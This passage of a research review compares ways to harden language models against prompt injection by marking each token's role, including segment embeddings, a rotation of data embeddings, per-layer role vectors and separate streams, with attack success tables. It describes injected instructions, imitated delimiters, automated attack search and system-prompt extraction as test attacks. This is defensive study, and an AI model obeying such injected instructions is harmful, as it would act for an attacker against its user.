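Here $e(w_t)$ is the ordinary embedding of token $w_t$, and $s(r_t)$ is a vector learned for its role $r_t$. The four roles are system, user, data and the model's own output. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the role vectors add only 16,384 parameters.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on two versions of Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with responses. One version was ordinary, and the other had instructions inserted into some of the data fields, as in *StruQ*. The table shows the share of attacks the models resisted.

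| Training data | Position of the attack text | Special delimiters only | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the data | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | Beginning and end | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| With inserted instructions | End of the data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| With inserted instructions | Beginning and end | 82.9% | 90.3% |

For attacks at the beginning and end, the signal alone added 10 percentage points, the data alone added 32, and the two together added almost 40. The data accounted for most of the improvement, but adding the signal to it still reduced failures from 17.1% to 9.7%.

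In a second set of experiments, on Llama-3-8B, segment embeddings raised resistance to prompt injection by 5 to 25 points, depending on the training data. Some of the other gains are less meaningful. The model trained on the most basic dataset was the best at resisting attempts to extract the system message, partly because it followed instructions poorly. When an attack worked, the model sometimes reproduced only part of the message, which counted as resistance.

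### A rotation of the data's embeddings

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found much less benefit from segment embeddings and propose a different operation. Their method leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair $(a, b)$ into

$$(-b,\; a)$$

so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), for example. The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters.

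The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary Alpaca examples, none of which contained attacks. The comparison models were trained on the same examples, with special tokens around the instruction and the data and a prompt explaining which was which. In the main test, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data. A model scored well if it carried out the unrelated instruction only when it appeared in the instruction. The rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 points.

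The next table gives attack success rates averaged over the six models. The last two rows cover the same kinds of attack that Wu and colleagues used.

| Test | Special tokens and prompt | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Attacks hidden in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Attacks at the end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Attacks at the beginning and end | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

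The average in the last row combines very different results. The rotation cut attack success from 45.3% to 7.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% in Mistral-7B. In the other four models the rate changed by less than 5 points, and in one of them it rose. The baseline for Qwen3-8B also varied widely between training runs.

The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to see how far the signal persisted through the layers. With either encoding, a classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input. In later layers, the advantage of segment embeddings mostly disappeared, while the rotated version remained the easiest to separate. This could explain why segment embeddings had so little effect here. The baseline's explanatory prompt may also have left less room for improvement.

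### Signals in every layer

If a signal fades after the input, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a role vector at every layer:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the representation of token $i$ at layer $j$, $k_i$ is the token's level of authority, and $S_j$ is a table of learned vectors for that layer. The model can therefore learn a different form of the signal for each stage of processing.

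They first trained three base models (models with pretraining only) on ordinary Alpaca examples, then on examples with inserted instructions. For the second stage they used either supervised fine-tuning or preference training on pairs of right and wrong responses. Hand-written attacks almost never succeeded against any of the resulting models, so they couldn't distinguish between the encodings. An automated search for effective attack text could:

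| Model and training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Vectors in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

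The training data is the same within each row, so this is good evidence that the encoding matters against a determined attacker. The training method can matter just as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, preference training with plain delimiters lowered attack success from 77% to 13%, about as much as the new encoding did under supervised training. Kariyappa and Suh didn't test their encoding on ordinary data alone, so these results can't show what it does without examples of attacks in the training data.

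A small experiment on Llama 3 also found that adding role vectors at every layer worked better than adding them only at the input. It used about 2,000 examples, some with long user messages containing invented conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. The model had to respond properly instead of continuing the pattern. Fine-tuning with role vectors reduced the influence of additional bad examples more than fine-tuning on the same data without the vectors. This comes close to testing misleading structure combined with a role signal, although the model had to resist a bad example rather than identify a sender.

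The signal also has to be strong enough for the model to notice. Qwen's internal representations were so large that role vectors of the default size barely changed them, and Kariyappa and Suh had to start with vectors five times as large. Zhang and colleagues let the model learn the strength of the signal. They also add a term to the attention scores:

$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + b(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the usual attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $b$ depends only on their roles. $b$ is strongly negative when the assistant's text attends to external content and close to zero when it attends to permitted sources.

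*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) argues that adding the same vector to every token of a role loses information about meaning, and proposes adjusting the vector to the surrounding text. This may preserve more meaning, but it also makes the role signal depend partly on content.

### A separate stream for each role

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and stop joining the roles into one sequence. The system text, the user's text and the assistant's reply run side by side, like columns in a table, and the model processes one row at a time. The probability of the next token in stream $h$ is

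$$p\left(y_t^{(h)} \mid y_{<t}^{(1)}, \dots, y_{<t}^{(H)}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of streams and $y_{<t}$ means everything before row $t$. Each stream has its own position numbers and its own learned vector. The streams are separate but not isolated, because every token can attend to earlier rows in all of them. An instruction in the user's stream can still influence the assistant.

The researchers rebuilt Alpaca as parallel streams and trained two base models on it, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They also trained a second copy of each on the same data merged into one stream. The training data contained no attacks. Parallel streams lowered the success rate of attacks like those used by Wu and colleagues from 76.0% to 42.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.7% to 41.9% in Qwen3-4B. They lowered the success rate of Tensor Trust attacks from 75.6% to 54.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.6% to 47.1%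 in Qwen3-4B. Gandalf attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against every version.

The comparison holds the data constant, but streams also change the position numbers, the attention pattern and the timing of replies, since the assistant can start answering while the user is still writing. So the role vectors may account for only part of the gain.

### Whether the signal needs crossed data

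One commenter in the online discussion of Ye and colleagues' work argued that neither remedy is enough alone. The commenter started from the earlier point about tags, that a model can minimize the loss without using a signal that always agrees with style in the training data.

This is correct about the loss, but models do use such signals to some extent. The rotation and the streams both improved resistance after training on ordinary data, and so did segment embeddings in one of the two studies. Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning strengthens the preference for genuine special tokens. Zverev and colleagues tested the signal's effect directly by replacing the rotated embeddings of an instruction inside the data with the unrotated ones used for real instructions. Across 1,000 examples, the model carried out the instruction almost twice as often after the change, even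 though the wording was the same. It had also obeyed some of the instructions when they were rotated, so it was using other cues too.

The commenter argues that crossed data has the opposite weakness, because without a separate signal the model may only get better at judging style and learn to reject text that sounds like an imitation. This is a reasonable criticism of datasets in which hostile text always has a low-authority tag. It doesn't apply when the same text appears under two tags and requires different responses, because a model that judged only style would respond the same way to both.

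The commenter's point would be more accurate as a warning that a model trained on crossed data may learn some other unreliable cue. After such training, the toy model of Edelman and colleagues treated imitated boundaries as real.

A signal on every token might prevent this, but the evidence is thin. Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams didn't test imitated special tokens. In the closest test by Wu and colleagues, the data contained an invented reply followed by a new instruction. After ordinary training, segment embeddings raised resistance from 7.2% to 40.4%. After training with inserted instructions, resistance was 100% with or without the embeddings. When the attack text also appeared at the beginning of the data, resistance was 91.4% without the embeddings and 99.5% with them.

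The commenter concluded that a model needs both the signal and the crossed data. Wu and colleagues tested four combinations, and their results support using both, though the data clearly helped even without the new signal. But they inserted instructions only in the data field, rather than crossing them in both directions, so the conclusion about style remains untested.

A direct test would be to train four models, one for each combination of ordinary or crossed data with ordinary tags or a role signal on every token. Researchers could then change the signal on a test message while keeping its words, and separately change its style while keeping the signal. If the model relies on the signal, only changing the signal should affect whether it treats the message as an instruction.

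The commenter added that crossed examples must require the right behaviour as well as the right label. Measurements by Zverev and colleagues support this by showing that a model can encode role internally without always acting on it. In the model without rotation, a classifier could reliably separate instructions from data after a few layers, yet the model still obeyed many instructions in the data.

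A strong signal could also worsen the problem of delegated authority described earlier. ASIDE is designed for systems in which external content, such as an email, is always data. If the user asks the assistant to follow the steps in an email, the email's tokens still have the data signal, so a model trained without such requests might ignore the steps.

### The pretraining objection

charlescye's suspicion that models inherit role habits from pretraining, and that these are hard to override later, is a problem for both remedies, because role signals and crossed examples usually arrive only in fine-tuning. If tags and style activate the same internal features, as Ye and colleagues found, the older habit would also be harder to separate from the new rule. The commenter who argued for combining the remedies therefore wanted to introduce the signal during pretraining.

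The experiments suggest that later training can change these habits but not remove them. All of the encodings above were added after pretraining, and some had large effects with only tens of thousands of training examples. But attacks still succeeded about 42% of the time against the models with separate streams. Most of the experiments also started from base models, so they show that a new signal can influence a model while it is learning to chat, but are weaker evidence on whether it can replace the habits of a finished chat model.

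Another researcher in the same discussion reported that some recent pilots of role encodings produced only small gains over their baselines. This is weak evidence without details of the pilots, but it agrees with the *ASIDE* results for segment embeddings.

None of the encoding studies tested a role signal throughout pretraining. Zverev and colleagues point out that learning separate embeddings for instructions and data during pretraining is hard in practice because web text has no labels showing which tokens are which. A developer could probably recover speakers from interviews, scripts and forum threads, but most text has no equivalent of a user or a tool. Introducing the signal at the start of instruction tuning would be much easier, and most of these studies did roughly that.

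### Costs and side effects

All of these remedies require further training, but they differ in how much else has to change. The table gives parameter counts for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | New parameters | Changes to the software that runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Style-crossed data | None | None |
| Segment embeddings, four roles | 16,384 | Supply a role for every token |
| Rotation | None | Supply a role for every token and rotate the data |
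| Vectors in every layer, three levels | 405,504 | Supply a role for every token to every layer |
| Separate streams | One vector per stream | Replace the position numbers, attention pattern and method of generation |

Even adding role vectors to every layer increases the model's size by only 0.005%. The larger drawback is that, to add them, a developer needs access to the model's weights and to the software that runs it. A company that uses a closed model through an online service can't add a role vector, but it may be able to fine-tune the model on crossed data.

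Data-only training has also worked on larger models. Guo and colleagues report that their conflict dataset is compatible with frontier models, while the security tests of segment embeddings, rotation, layer vectors and streams used models of at most 13 billion parameters.

Segment embeddings and rotation need less data preparation than crossed data because they can use existing instruction datasets once software has labelled the roles. Crossed data requires rewriting messages and checking that their meaning hasn't changed. Streams also need new data. Su and colleagues had language models convert ordinary conversations into streams, then used another model to check that no reply relied on words that hadn't yet arrived.

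The effects on ordinary tasks were mostly small. Segment embeddings changed scores on a general helpfulness test by less than 2 points in the Alpaca experiments. On 691 harmless requests from real users, they made the model comply about 10% more often after training on the basic dataset, but slightly less often after training on the other two. Vectors in every layer usually did little harm, though they lowered helpfulness by 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training. In the small Llama 3 experiment, role vectors made the model worse at continuing sequences of numbers, a task where it should follow earlier examples. Streams barely changed instruction-following in Qwen2.5-7B and improved it by 8 to 10 points in Qwen3-4B.

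The tests of segment embeddings, rotation and layer vectors used single-exchange conversations, so they do not show how these methods affect long agent tasks, where a signal on every token should be most useful.
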